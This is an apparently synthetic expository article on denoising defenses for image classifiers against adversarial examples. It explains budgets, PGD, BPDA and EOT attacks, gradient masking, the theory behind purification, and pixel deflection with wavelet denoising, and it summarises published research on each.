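# Denoising inputs to defend classifiers against adversarial examples

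## Evasion attacks and how a denoising defense is tested

Machine-learning classifiers assign labels to images, sounds or text. Input denoising defends them against inputs that someone has altered slightly to get a wrong label. The classifier stays the same, but a separate function, the denoiser, cleans each input before the classifier labels it. Denoisers range from a few lines of code that average neighboring pixels or round their values, through JPEG compression, to large generative models that redraw the whole picture.

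An evasion attack alters the input to a trained model rather than the data the model learns from. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) sorts most defenses into three approaches: training the classifier on altered inputs, detecting and rejecting such inputs, and removing the alteration before classification. It counts more than thirty published defenses that later analysis has shown to be ineffective. Given this record, how researchers test a denoiser matters as much as how it works.

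### Adversarial examples and the budget

A classifier f takes an input x, such as the pixel values of an image, and returns a score for every possible label. Its answer is the label with the highest score. An adversarial example is an altered input x′ that is close to x but that f labels incorrectly, and the difference x′ − x is the perturbation. An untargeted attack succeeds if it produces any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, which is harder. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) notes that most papers report whichever result is stronger, so attack papers tend to use targeted attacks and defense papers untargeted ones.

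The budget, ε, is the largest perturbation that a test allows, so it defines how close an adversarial example must stay to the original image. It usually limits the change to any one pixel value (the ℓ∞ norm). Image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so under a budget of 8/255 a value of 120 may end up anywhere between 112 and 128, and every other value in the image may change by as much at the same time. Many papers rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1 and write the same budget as 0.031. The ℓ2 norm instead limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so an attacker can change a few values a lot or many values slightly. A color image of 32 × 32 pixels holds 3,072 values. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale, an attacker could shift one of them by half its range, or all of them by a little over 2/255.

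Real attackers have no reason to respect such limits. Someone disguising malware, for example, can change the program as much as they like as long as it still does its harm. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defenses, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) accept this but keep the small budgets because such budgets make claims precise enough to refute. They argue that a classifier that fails under a tiny perturbation will almost certainly fail under more realistic attacks too. Withstanding tiny perturbations, however, does not show that a classifier would withstand realistic attacks.

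### Test sets and accuracy

Three image datasets recur in this literature. MNIST consists of small grayscale pictures of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 of 32 × 32 color pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet of much larger photographs in a thousand classes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used standard undefended classifiers with accuracies of 99.3% on MNIST, 95% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on ImageNet. A result on MNIST is weak evidence about the other two. A fair budget, the limit on how much an attacker may change an image, also depends on the dataset. People can often still read an MNIST digit after every pixel has shifted by up to 0.3 of its range, while a shift of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 pictures unrecognizable. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set the budgets of their public leaderboard at 8/255 (ℓ∞) and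 0.5 (ℓ2) for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 for ImageNet.

Clean accuracy is the share of inputs that the system classifies correctly when nobody is attacking. Denoisers can lower it because removing perturbations may also remove detail. Where attacks are rare and mistakes do little harm, the defense may not be worth even a small loss of accuracy.

Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of inputs that the system classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing that exactly is intractable for networks of realistic size, so researchers run an attack and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right and an attack then flips 60 of those. Its robust accuracy under that attack is 30%. This figure is an upper bound, because a better attack may flip some of the remaining 30 images. For the same reason, a tester who runs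 several attacks should count an image as robust only if it is classified correctly under all of them. With a random denoiser, the same image can get different labels on different runs. The discussion of attacks on diffusion models covers the rules for counting those cases.

### Why put a denoiser in front

A system that places a denoiser g before a classifier f computes f(g(x)). Papers on generative denoisers usually call g a purifier. An operator can add g to a classifier that somebody else trained without changing the classifier. The main alternative, adversarial training, generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the classifier to label them correctly. This requires running an attack inside the training loop, which Athalye and colleagues noted in 2018 was difficult at the scale of ImageNet. They also noted that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited protection when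 the attacker uses a different distance measure. A denoiser need not assume any particular attack, because if it returned every altered image to something like its original, it would not matter how the attacker had made the perturbation.

Whether g does that for perturbations made with g in mind is another matter, and testing it takes an attack on the whole pipeline.

### Projected gradient descent

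The usual starting point is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form popularized by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. It needs a loss L(f(x), y), a number that grows as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the direction and rate in which a small change would move that loss. Under an ℓ∞ budget, PGD repeats one update:

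xₜ₊₁ = Proj( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

Each pixel value moves by a small step α in whichever direction raises the loss. Proj then clips any value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. With steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, a pixel that starts at 120 and has a positive gradient throughout reaches 128 in four steps and stays there. Attackers commonly try several random starting points inside the budget. The fast gradient sign method, an older and much weaker attack, takes a single step of the full size ε.

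Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a handful of images and found that the final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. This conjecture depends on gradients that carry information about the loss, which a denoiser can remove. Even without a denoiser, PGD can fail because of a badly chosen step size or loss function. To address this, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined two self-adjusting versions of PGD with two other attacks into AutoAttack, which requires no tuning. They proposed it as the minimum test for any new defense.

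### What the attacker knows

The same update can give very different results depending on what the attacker feeds into it. An unaware attacker computes the perturbation on f alone, as if there were no denoiser. A black-box attacker lacks the weights and gradients but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs, and may well know that a denoiser is in use. A white-box attacker has full access to the classifier and the denoiser. If the denoiser makes random choices, the white-box attacker normally knows how it makes them but can't predict their outcomes. Labels vary between papers. *PurSAMERE* (2026) uses "gray-box" for an attacker who has the classifier but not the purifier and attacks the classifier directly, which amounts to an unaware attack.

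Denoisers often look excellent against attackers who are unaware of the defense. Athalye and Carlini (2018) argue in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* that this kind of security is not useful. Any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place and try to get around it. A year earlier, Carlini had helped define the unaware ("oblivious") attacker as an extremely weak opponent, to show that some defenses could not stop even that. Unaware attacks can therefore expose a bad defense, but stopping them is weak evidence of security, since many earlier schemes had done so too. The black-box setting, which people sometimes confuse with the unaware one, hides only the defense's exact parameters from the attacker.

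An operator should not rely on keeping the denoiser secret. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the attacker knows the method. A defender may keep a small secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for each input meet both conditions. The design of a denoiser hardly meets the first, because replacing it means building another. Carlini and colleagues also argue for white-box tests even where real attackers would have less access, because a system that withstands a white-box attacker also withstands a black-box one, while the reverse does not necessarily hold.

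Hence the demand for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs after the defense is final and with full knowledge of it.

### Gradient masking

A white-box PGD attack on f(g(x)) can fail because no adversarial example exists within the budget, or because the gradient doesn't lead the attacker to the ones that exist. The second condition is called gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that the design of the defense makes inevitable, and they traced it to three causes. Some defenses contain operations with no usable derivative, such as rounding or JPEG compression. Some make random choices, so a gradient computed on one run misleads on the next. Others pass the input through a long loop of computations, which makes the gradient vanish or explode during backpropagation.

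Their case study covered nine defenses from ICLR 2018, all of which claimed white-box robustness. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the budgets set by the original papers. The sample is small, but the argument doesn't depend on its size. Masking a gradient disables only one method of finding adversarial examples and doesn't remove the examples themselves, so an attacker can try another method.

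### A stand-in for the missing gradient

Rounding shows the problem clearly. Suppose g rounds each pixel value to the nearest of four levels (0, 85, 170 and 255). A value of 120 becomes 85, and so do 119 and 121. Changing the pixel this slightly doesn't affect the output of g or the loss, so the true gradient is exactly zero and PGD stays where it started. Yet the threshold between 85 and 170 is 127.5, and a budget of 8/255 is enough to raise the pixel from 120 to 128, which changes the output of g by 85, from 85 to 170.

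Athalye and colleagues devised backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for such cases. By the chain rule, the gradient of the whole pipeline is the gradient of the classifier at the cleaned image, multiplied by the derivative of g. Here the second factor is zero, so the attacker replaces it with the derivative of some smooth function that behaves roughly like g. Since a denoiser should return something close to its input, the simplest candidate is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1:

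∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇L(f(z), y), taken at z = g(x)

At each step, the attacker runs the real denoiser on the current image and passes the result to the classifier. The attacker then works out which change to the cleaned image would increase the loss, and moves the uncleaned image in that direction. In the rounding example, suppose the loss would rise if the cleaned value of 85 were higher. The attacker then raises the pixel from 120 to 128 in four steps. The output of g stays at 85 for the first three steps and jumps to 170 on the fourth.

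Each BPDA step is inexact, so the attack often needs more steps than ordinary PGD. It also has to use the real denoiser in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes, the attack became many times less effective or stopped working.

The identity is a poor stand-in for g when g changes its input a lot. For example, if g returned the photographic negative of an image, raising a pixel would lower the output, and the identity would send every step the wrong way. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) mapped how different denoisers respond to clean images in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. Mean filters, Gaussian filters and JPEG compression largely preserved the structure of the image and stayed near the identity. Diffusion purifiers, which add random noise to an image and then remove it with a generative model,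 made strong structured changes. The researchers use this difference to explain why BPDA works reasonably well on filters and compression but much less well on diffusion.

Attackers then need a more accurate gradient. They can differentiate through every step of the denoiser, recomputing intermediate results during the backward pass to save memory. They can also run the same diffusion process with fewer, longer steps, which *NADD* (2026) describes as the most precise of the approximations. Both methods take a lot of computation, and some tests still treat the denoiser as the identity when computing gradients. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) does this for a diffusion purifier, citing the computation needed for the exact gradient. Robustness figures from such a test don't show how well the defense would withstand an attack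 with a better gradient.

When g contains a loop that makes the gradient vanish, the attacker can also avoid differentiating g by searching only among images that g would leave unchanged.

### Averaging over randomness

If g makes random choices, a perturbation that works for one draw may fail on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by averaging. It comes from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, who wanted physical objects that would fool a classifier from any angle. They optimized the surface pattern of a model turtle over randomly sampled viewpoints, lighting and camera noise, then printed it in 3D. An ImageNet classifier labeled it a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. A random denoiser puts the attacker in much the same position, with an unpredictable transformation between the image and the classifier. So at every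 PGD step the attacker runs the denoiser n times with fresh randomness, giving g₁ to gₙ, and follows the average:

∇ₓ E[L(f(g(x)), y)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ L(f(gᵢ(x)), y)

A common setting for attacking diffusion purifiers on CIFAR-10, which both *NADD* and *AMRM-Pure* (2026) use, is 200 steps with 20 random draws each. That requires 4,000 forward and backward passes through the denoiser for a single image. On ImageNet, *NADD* uses only 20 steps. When g is random and also lacks a usable derivative, attackers combine the two techniques as BPDA+EOT. *PurSAMERE* removes the need for averaging by fixing the random seed and giving it to the attacker.

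### Checking the attack

No standard test covers most of these systems. Croce and colleagues' leaderboard excludes any classifier with zero gradients, random behavior or an optimization loop at inference, because the team knows of no single attack that reliably evaluates all such systems. Nineteen of the twenty purifiers that Wang and colleagues list are random or non-differentiable. Each needs an attack adapted to it, and it is easy to adapt one badly. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses they took from leading conferences, even though almost all of the original papers included an adaptive evaluation. These evaluations often reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without adapting it to the new one. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. That already looks too strong, since in 2025 an ensemble of AI agents broke 37% of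 the real-world defenses in *AutoAdvExBench*.

It is a sign of a weak attack if one large step succeeds more often than many small ones, if an attack without gradients succeeds more often than one with them, or if random guessing within the perturbation budget finds adversarial examples that PGD missed. If doubling the number of steps raises the success rate, the original attack had not converged.

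*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) carefully tests purifiers for AI agents that read web pages as images. Its attack differentiates exactly through every denoising step, averages over noise draws and uses BPDA only for JPEG. On 20 pages, the attack ran to 180 steps with a smaller step size to check that it had converged. On 10 pages, the budget rose in stages from 8/255 to 128/255 to check for gradient masking. A budget of half the pixel range lets an attacker turn any picture plain gray, so if accuracy is still better than chance at 128/255, the attack is flawed.

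## Why removing variability can cancel a perturbation, and why it may not

Denoisers work in different ways, but they all map many nearby inputs to nearly the same output. Rounding, for example, sends every pixel value within an interval to a single level. If a denoiser g produces the same output for an image x and its perturbed version x + δ, the classifier must give both the same label, though that label may be wrong. A denoiser that turned every image plain gray would cancel every perturbation, but it would also remove the information the classifier needs to distinguish a cat from a truck.

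Designers rely on two assumptions to avoid this. The fine-detail assumption is that perturbations lie in details that don't determine an image's class, such as small differences between neighboring pixels. The natural-data assumption, often called the manifold assumption, is that natural images occupy only a low-dimensional part of the space of all possible images (the manifold) and that perturbations push an image off it. If so, moving the image back toward natural data should undo the attack. Either assumption can hold for a perturbation computed on the classifier alone and fail for one computed to account for the denoiser.

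### A four-pixel example

Suppose a linear classifier with weights w = (3, −1, 2, −2) gives an image x the score w·x − 0.6, where a positive score means a correct answer. For x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6), w·x is 2.7 − 0.5 + 1.6 − 1.2 = 2.6, so the score is 2.0. If each entry of x can change by at most ε, the most damaging perturbation is −ε·sign(w) = (−ε, +ε, −ε, +ε). It lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 8ε, so the score reaches zero at ε = 2.0/8 = 0.25.

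A denoiser A, placed in front of the classifier, replaces pixels 1 and 2 with their average, and pixels 3 and 4 with theirs. The clean image becomes (0.7, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7) and its score drops to 0.8. The unaware perturbation lowers one pixel in each pair and raises the other by the same amount, so it averages to zero. The score stays at 0.8 for any ε that keeps every pixel in its valid range, so the defense would look perfectly robust if tested with this attack alone.

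An attacker who knows about the denoiser uses the gradient of the whole pipeline. Because w·(Ax) = (Aᵀw)·x, the denoiser and classifier together form another linear classifier, with weights Aᵀw = (1, 1, 0, 0). The attacker lowers pixels 1 and 2 together, which averaging can't undo. The score falls by 2ε and reaches zero at ε = 0.8/2 = 0.4. At that budget the image is (0.5, 0.1, 0.8, 0.6), and A turns it into (0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7). The denoiser has raised the necessary budget from 0.25 to 0.4, which is a modest gain.

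The budget an attacker needs is the clean score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. Averaging cut that sum by a factor of 4, from 8 to 2, but it also cut the score by a factor of 2.5, from 2.0 to 0.8, because differences between neighboring pixels had contributed 1.2 of the original score. In an image where all four pixels are 0.7, there are no such differences, so the score is 0.8 with or without the denoiser. The fine-detail assumption holds exactly for that image, and the budget quadruples from 0.1 to 0.4.

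If the constant is 1 instead of 0.6, the original image scores 1.6 without the denoiser and 0.4 with it. The attacker then needs a budget of 1.6/8 = 0.2 without the denoiser and 0.4/2 = 0.2 with it, so the denoiser no longer helps, because averaging has removed class information in the same proportion as sensitivity. With a constant of 1.2, the denoiser makes the attack easier, lowering the necessary budget from 0.175 to 0.1. With 1.5, the system with the denoiser misclassifies the clean image. Diffusion purifiers face the same trade-off. According to *NADD*, adding too much noise before denoising destroys an image's overall content and causes more misclassifications.

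### Removing part of a known perturbation

A real denoiser changes the image and the perturbation together, so it is hard to tell whether a wrong label comes from leftover perturbation or from damage to the image. Niu, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses*, separated the two effects. They attacked a standard classifier, ResNet-152, on 10,000 ImageNet images, using PGD and the single-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Since they had the clean and attacked versions of every image, they knew each perturbation exactly. They removed part of it and added the rest back to the clean image. No actual denoiser can be that precise, and the procedure does not reduce the classifier's 79% accuracy on clean images.

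Deleting a random half of the FGSM perturbation hardly helped at 4/255 or 8/255. Deleting 80% of it at 8/255 raised accuracy only from 11% to 17%. At 1/255, accuracy after the same deletion was still nearly 30 percentage points below accuracy on clean inputs. Gaussian noise had no obvious effect on the classifier, so the pattern of the perturbation caused the damage, rather than noise as such.

These results are plausible because an attack at 8/255 is far stronger than it needs to be, and a defense that removes most of the perturbation may still leave enough to fool the classifier. For a linear score, keeping a random fifth of the perturbation does about as much damage as cutting the budget from 8/255 to 1.6/255. In the same paper, FGSM at 1/255 reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 16.4%.

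Niu and colleagues also tested the common belief that perturbations are mainly high-frequency detail. They used a wavelet transform to split each perturbation into one band of coarse averages and three bands of fine detail. Under PGD at 8/255, accuracy was 2% after they deleted the coarse band and 0% after they deleted any single fine band. Deleting all three fine bands wasn't enough either, so the coarse part of a perturbation can fool the classifier by itself. Accuracy rose to 70% when they deleted the coarse band and two of the fine ones. Each band holds a quarter of the coefficients, so these last two deletions removed the same amount, and the difference in accuracy came from which bands were removed.

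A third test used the internal code of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. Removing 75% of the change the attack caused in this code brought accuracy to about 48%.

Random deletion is a crude model of a denoiser. Averaging completely removes a perturbation of one particular shape, as in the four-pixel example, but random deletion never does. The study therefore doesn't rule out a denoiser that restores most labels, but it shows that the share of a perturbation removed is a poor measure of protection.

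The team's defense compresses all four bands. It reached 53.7% accuracy against PGD at 8/255, compared with 27.1% for JPEG, but lowered clean accuracy from 78.9% to 70%. An adaptive attack succeeded only about 3% of the time after 50 steps, but it targeted randomly chosen labels, so the low success rate is weak evidence of robustness.

### Fine detail that carries class information

The four-pixel classifier drew part of its score from differences between neighbors. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that real classifiers do much the same. They define a feature as any function φ that turns an input into a number. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

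E[y · φ(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation in an allowed set Δ:

E[min over δ in Δ of y · φ(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. It helps predict the class of ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse it with a small change.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly so that a standard classifier assigned it to another class, then relabeled the image with that class. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labeled "cat". They trained a new classifier only on these apparently mislabeled images and tested it on ordinary ones. With randomly chosen false classes, it got 63.3% right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% after normal training. In a stricter version, every class had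 one fixed false label, so a classifier that relied on the visible content of the training images would consistently answer wrongly on the test. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The new classifier must have learned from the perturbations, so these contained patterns that also occur in natural images of the false class.

This undermines the fine-detail assumption. A denoiser that deletes such patterns removes something that both the attacker can exploit and the classifier uses. It may not be possible to separate these patterns from visible content. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) hypothesizes that many non-robust features respond to small parts of meaningful features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

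Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* that some adversarial examples don't depend on such features. They compared each attacked network with four others that they had trained in the same way from different random starting weights. A perturbation that exploits real patterns in the data should affect the other four as well. If it affects only the attacked network, they call it an adversarial bug, a weakness specific to that network's weights.

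Simple processing works well against bugs. Crawford and colleagues built perturbations at 16/255 to leave the other networks unaffected, then applied random flips, crops, small rotations and color changes. This restored the correct label for about 86% of the images, whereas 95% of ordinary PGD examples at the same budget kept the false label. Bugs are common only in weak attacks. By the loosest of the study's three thresholds, they made up about 40% of successful PGD examples on CIFAR-10 at 3/255 but only 0.2% at 8/255, the usual test budget. A defense that looks effective against tiny perturbations may therefore be removing mostly bugs.

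### How far perturbations leave natural data

The natural-data assumption has better support, at least for standard attacks. *PixelDefend* (Song, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) used a generative model to estimate how probable an image is under the training data, and found that adversarial examples lie mainly in low-probability regions. Its defense moves each input back toward more probable images. *GeoDetect* (2026) similarly reports that attacks on CLIP, a model that represents images and text in a shared space, push an image's representation into directions that clean images rarely use.

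*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates the dimension of the set of images that a CIFAR-10 classifier assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. Natural images of one class vary along roughly 10 to 20 dimensions, depending on the measure. For a standard network, the set of confidently classified images had about 3,060 dimensions out of a possible 3,072, and most of the images in it look like noise to people. A set with so many dimensions comes close to almost any image, so a small perturbation is enough to move an image into the set for a wrong class. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets were more robust, though even the best still had about 250 dimensions. This is a correlation between networks, not a test of denoisers, but the findings suggest that most perturbations that produce a wrong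 label move the image away from natural images, which would give a denoiser plenty to remove. However, a denoiser does not shrink the classifier's sets, so any perturbation that remains can still put the image in a wrong one.

Some perturbations survive because an attacker does not have to leave the manifold. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found that ordinary adversarial examples leave it, but that an attacker who has an approximation of the manifold can compute adversarial examples on it. The paper equates resistance to these on-manifold examples with generalization, the ability to classify new natural images correctly, which a denoiser that returns images to the manifold does not improve. Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend with knowledge of the defense and cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the reported 46% to 9%. In *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories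 to Data Manifolds* (2026), the attack includes a denoiser. It uses operations such as resizing or rounding to suppress the off-manifold part of a perturbation, which tends to fail on models other than the one used to compute it, while staying within the budget.

### Bringing images together without restoring them

Purification can move an attacked image farther from the original, although people often describe it as restoring the original. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) measured these distances on CIFAR-10. PGD at 8/255 moved images an average ℓ2 distance of 1.08 from the clean version, and purification with a standard diffusion model increased that distance to 3.64. The purified images were also less similar to the originals by a measure of visual structure. The response maps in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise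 suggest that purifiers mostly weaken or redirect perturbations and seldom reverse them.

What the purifier did was bring neighboring images together. When Liu and Wei held its random choices fixed, a cloud of images with a radius of 1.00 around a clean one shrank to 0.24 after purification, around a new center. They call the ratio of the distance after purification to the distance before it the compression rate:

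‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

In the four-pixel example, this is 0 for the unaware perturbation and 1 for the aware one.

Compression predicted robustness closely. With the random choices fixed and known to the attacker, a purifier with an average compression rate of 0.55 had a robust accuracy of 0.1%. Accuracy rose to 8.6% at a rate of 0.30, 23.7% at 0.23, and 35.3% at 0.20, because compression effectively reduces the attacker's perturbation budget. A rate of 0.23 shrinks a perturbation of 8/255 to about 2/255, which is still enough to fool the classifier on most images but not all. Liu and Wei used this relation and the distances at which the bare classifier fails to predict an accuracy of 26.0% at a rate of 0.23, slightly above the measured 23.7%. For another version of the purifier, they predicted 40.9% and measured 34.9%. One possible cause they give is that compression is uneven, since their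 rates are averages over random perturbations and an attacker can look for directions that shrink less.

Their theory also identifies those directions. Suppose natural data follow a Gaussian distribution and each denoising step of size h moves an image toward more probable values. Along a direction in which the data have variance σ², the step multiplies a perturbation by 1 − h/σ². With h = 0.08, one step shrinks a perturbation to 20% of its size where the variance is 0.1, but only to 92% where it is 1. Natural images differ most along high-variance directions, so the purifier largely preserves perturbations that resemble natural variation. Liu and Wei observed the same tendency in real diffusion models, although the rates didn't match the Gaussian formula exactly.

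### Randomness and invariance

Many denoisers also rely on random choices for protection. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that this protection conflicts with clean accuracy. A classifier is invariant to a random transformation if it gives every input the same label before and after the transformation, for every random draw. Good clean accuracy requires invariance, which developers usually obtain by fine-tuning the classifier on transformed images. But the transformation never changes a fully invariant classifier's label, even on attacked images, so it can't protect the classifier.

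Their worked case has one-dimensional inputs. Class +1 follows a normal distribution around +1 and class −1 one around −1, both with variance 1, and the classifier returns the sign of x. The defense adds random noise with mean 1 and variance σ². This centers class −1 on the decision threshold, so the classifier gets half of that class wrong without any attack. Fine-tuning corresponds to moving the threshold from 0 to 1, and a majority vote over many draws then removes the remaining effect of the noise. Gao and colleagues measure robustness as the share of initially correct answers that survive an attack. Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and Ψ for the same with variance 1 + σ². With σ = 1 and ε = 0.5, their formulas give the following figures:

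| System | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Surviving share | Formula for the surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% | Φ(1 − ε) / Φ(1) |
| Noise, threshold unchanged | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% | [Ψ(−ε) + Ψ(2 − ε)] / [Ψ(0) + Ψ(2)] |
| Noise, threshold moved | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% | Ψ(1 − ε) / Ψ(1) |
| Noise, threshold moved, majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% | Φ(1 − ε) / Φ(1) |

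The surviving share is highest where clean accuracy is lowest, and it returns to its original value once the vote restores clean accuracy. The defense never improves robust accuracy over all inputs. Gao and colleagues prove that in this setting, the robustness a defense provides, measured as the surviving share, strictly decreases as invariance rises. The theorem doesn't automatically extend to real images, so they also ran experiments.

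They used ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and attacked with full knowledge of the defense and a perturbation limit of 8/255. One defense, BaRT, applies a random series of transformations to each image, and they used up to six. After they fine-tuned the classifier on transformed images, clean accuracy rose above 90% and the attack succeeded on nearly every image. Their other defense added Gaussian noise. At high noise levels, targeted attacks almost never succeeded before fine-tuning but succeeded much more often afterwards. Crawford and colleagues' results for ordinary PGD examples fit this pattern, since the flips, crops and rotations that failed to remove the false labels were the ones the network had seen in training.

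Many random defenses aren't random enough to hinder an attacker. Gao and colleagues repeated published attacks on five of them without EOT, which averages over random draws. With suitable step sizes and numbers of steps, the attacks still succeeded at least 96% of the time. But against strong Gaussian noise on ImageNet, averaging raised the success rate from 34.8% to 40.3% for the same number of gradient computations.

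Under this argument, a denoiser could still help if it changed the classifier's answer on attacked images but not on natural ones, which Gao and colleagues suggest as an aim for future defenses. This is possible because clean accuracy requires the label to be the same with and without the transformation only for natural inputs, whereas full invariance requires it for every possible input.

A theorem in *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) limits how cleanly a defense can separate the two. It concerns filters against prompt injection (malicious instructions in a language model's input), but the mathematics is general. Suppose a score varies continuously over a connected space of inputs, with inputs on both sides of a safety threshold. Suppose also that a random defense leaves the average score of every safe input unchanged, and that the average score after the defense is continuous. Then at least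 one input has a score exactly at the threshold before the defense and an average score exactly at the threshold after it. This is because the scores before and after the defense agree for all safe inputs, so by continuity they also agree at the boundary of the safe region.

The theorem only weakly limits denoisers. It doesn't apply to the four-pixel example, because averaging changed the clean score from 2.0 to 0.8. It also doesn't apply to a defense that rejects inputs abruptly, so that the average score jumps. Even where it does apply, a single point on the threshold may not be near any natural image.

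## Swapping and averaging neighboring pixels

Neighboring pixels in a photograph usually have similar values, so a denoiser can replace a pixel with one of its neighbors, or with an average of several, and the picture still looks much the same. In *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018) replaced pixels with neighboring ones to protect ImageNet classifiers without retraining them. The defense did very well against attacks not designed to counter it, but an adaptive attack defeated it completely the same year.

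### Pixel deflection step by step

The algorithm picks a random pixel, picks a second one at random from a square around it, and copies the second pixel's value into the first. It repeats this K times. For example, if it picks the pixel at (150, 80), with value 120, and then the neighbor at (154, 73), with value 131, both pixels have the value 131 in the output. People often call this a swap, although the neighbor's value doesn't change.

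The square extends r pixels in every direction from its center, so the usual setting of r = 10 gives a 21 × 21 pixel square. With K = 100, the algorithm changes at most about one in 900 pixels of a 299 × 299 image.

Prakash and colleagues steer the replacements away from the object in the picture. Most attacks perturb the whole image, while a classifier relies mainly on the region that contains the object, so changing the background should disturb the attack more than the classification. To locate the object, they use class activation maps, which show where in the image a network finds evidence for a class c:

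M_c(x, y) = Σₖ wₖᶜ · fₖ(x, y)

Here fₖ is the k-th output channel of the last convolutional layer, and wₖᶜ is the weight of that channel for class c. On an attacked image, the top class is probably wrong, so its map may highlight the wrong place. But the correct class is often still among the next most likely classes, so Prakash and colleagues combine the maps of the top five, giving the i-th a weight of 1/2ⁱ. They then scale the result to a maximum of 1. The algorithm replaces a candidate pixel with probability 1 − v, where v is the value of the map at that pixel, so it replaces about one candidate in ten where v is 0.9.

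They chose not to blank out the background because classifiers use it as context. For example, a network may classify an airplane with less confidence without the sky behind it.

The map adds little. The replacements alone restored the correct label for 73.5% of the images that FGSM had caused the classifier to misclassify, and adding the map raised this to 74.6%. For DeepFool, another tested attack, adding the map lowered the figure slightly, from 91.4% to 91.1%.

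### Wavelet denoising

Replacement leaves isolated specks, which a second stage smooths out. It separates brightness from color and applies a wavelet transform. In the simplest case, the transform turns two neighboring values a and b into a coarse part, (a + b)/√2, and a difference, (a − b)/√2. Soft thresholding then moves each coefficient c toward zero by a threshold T, and sets it to zero if it was smaller than T to begin with:

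Q(c) = sign(c) · max(0, |c| − T)

Inverting the transform gives the cleaned image. With T = 4 applied to the difference, the neighbors 120 and 128 become 122.8 and 125.2, so most of the gap between them disappears. The neighbors 50 and 200, which probably lie on either side of an edge, become 52.8 and 197.2.

Prakash and colleagues set T separately for each band of coefficients with a rule called BayesShrink:

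T = σ² / σₓ

σ is the assumed standard deviation of the noise, which they fixed at 0.04, and σₓ is the standard deviation of the image's own coefficients in that band. A band with strong content, say σₓ = 0.2, gets a threshold of 0.008 and loses little. A nearly empty band with σₓ = 0.02 gets 0.08, which removes most of what it contains.

An older rule, VisuShrink, uses a single threshold of σ√(2 ln N) for an image of N pixels, which is about 0.19 for a 299 × 299 image. Replacing BayesShrink with VisuShrink lowered accuracy under FGSM from 81.5% to 63.8%.

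Hard thresholding, which deletes small coefficients and leaves the rest unchanged, did far worse, with only 39.5% accuracy on clean images. Prakash and colleagues attribute this to excessive blurring. However, at the same threshold T, hard thresholding never changes a coefficient more than soft thresholding does, so a higher threshold probably explains much of the gap.

### Results against unaware attacks

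The main test used a ResNet-50 classifier and 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images. Prakash and colleagues tested the defense only on the 76% of images that the classifier got right, so accuracy without an attack or a defense is 100%. All the attacks were untargeted.

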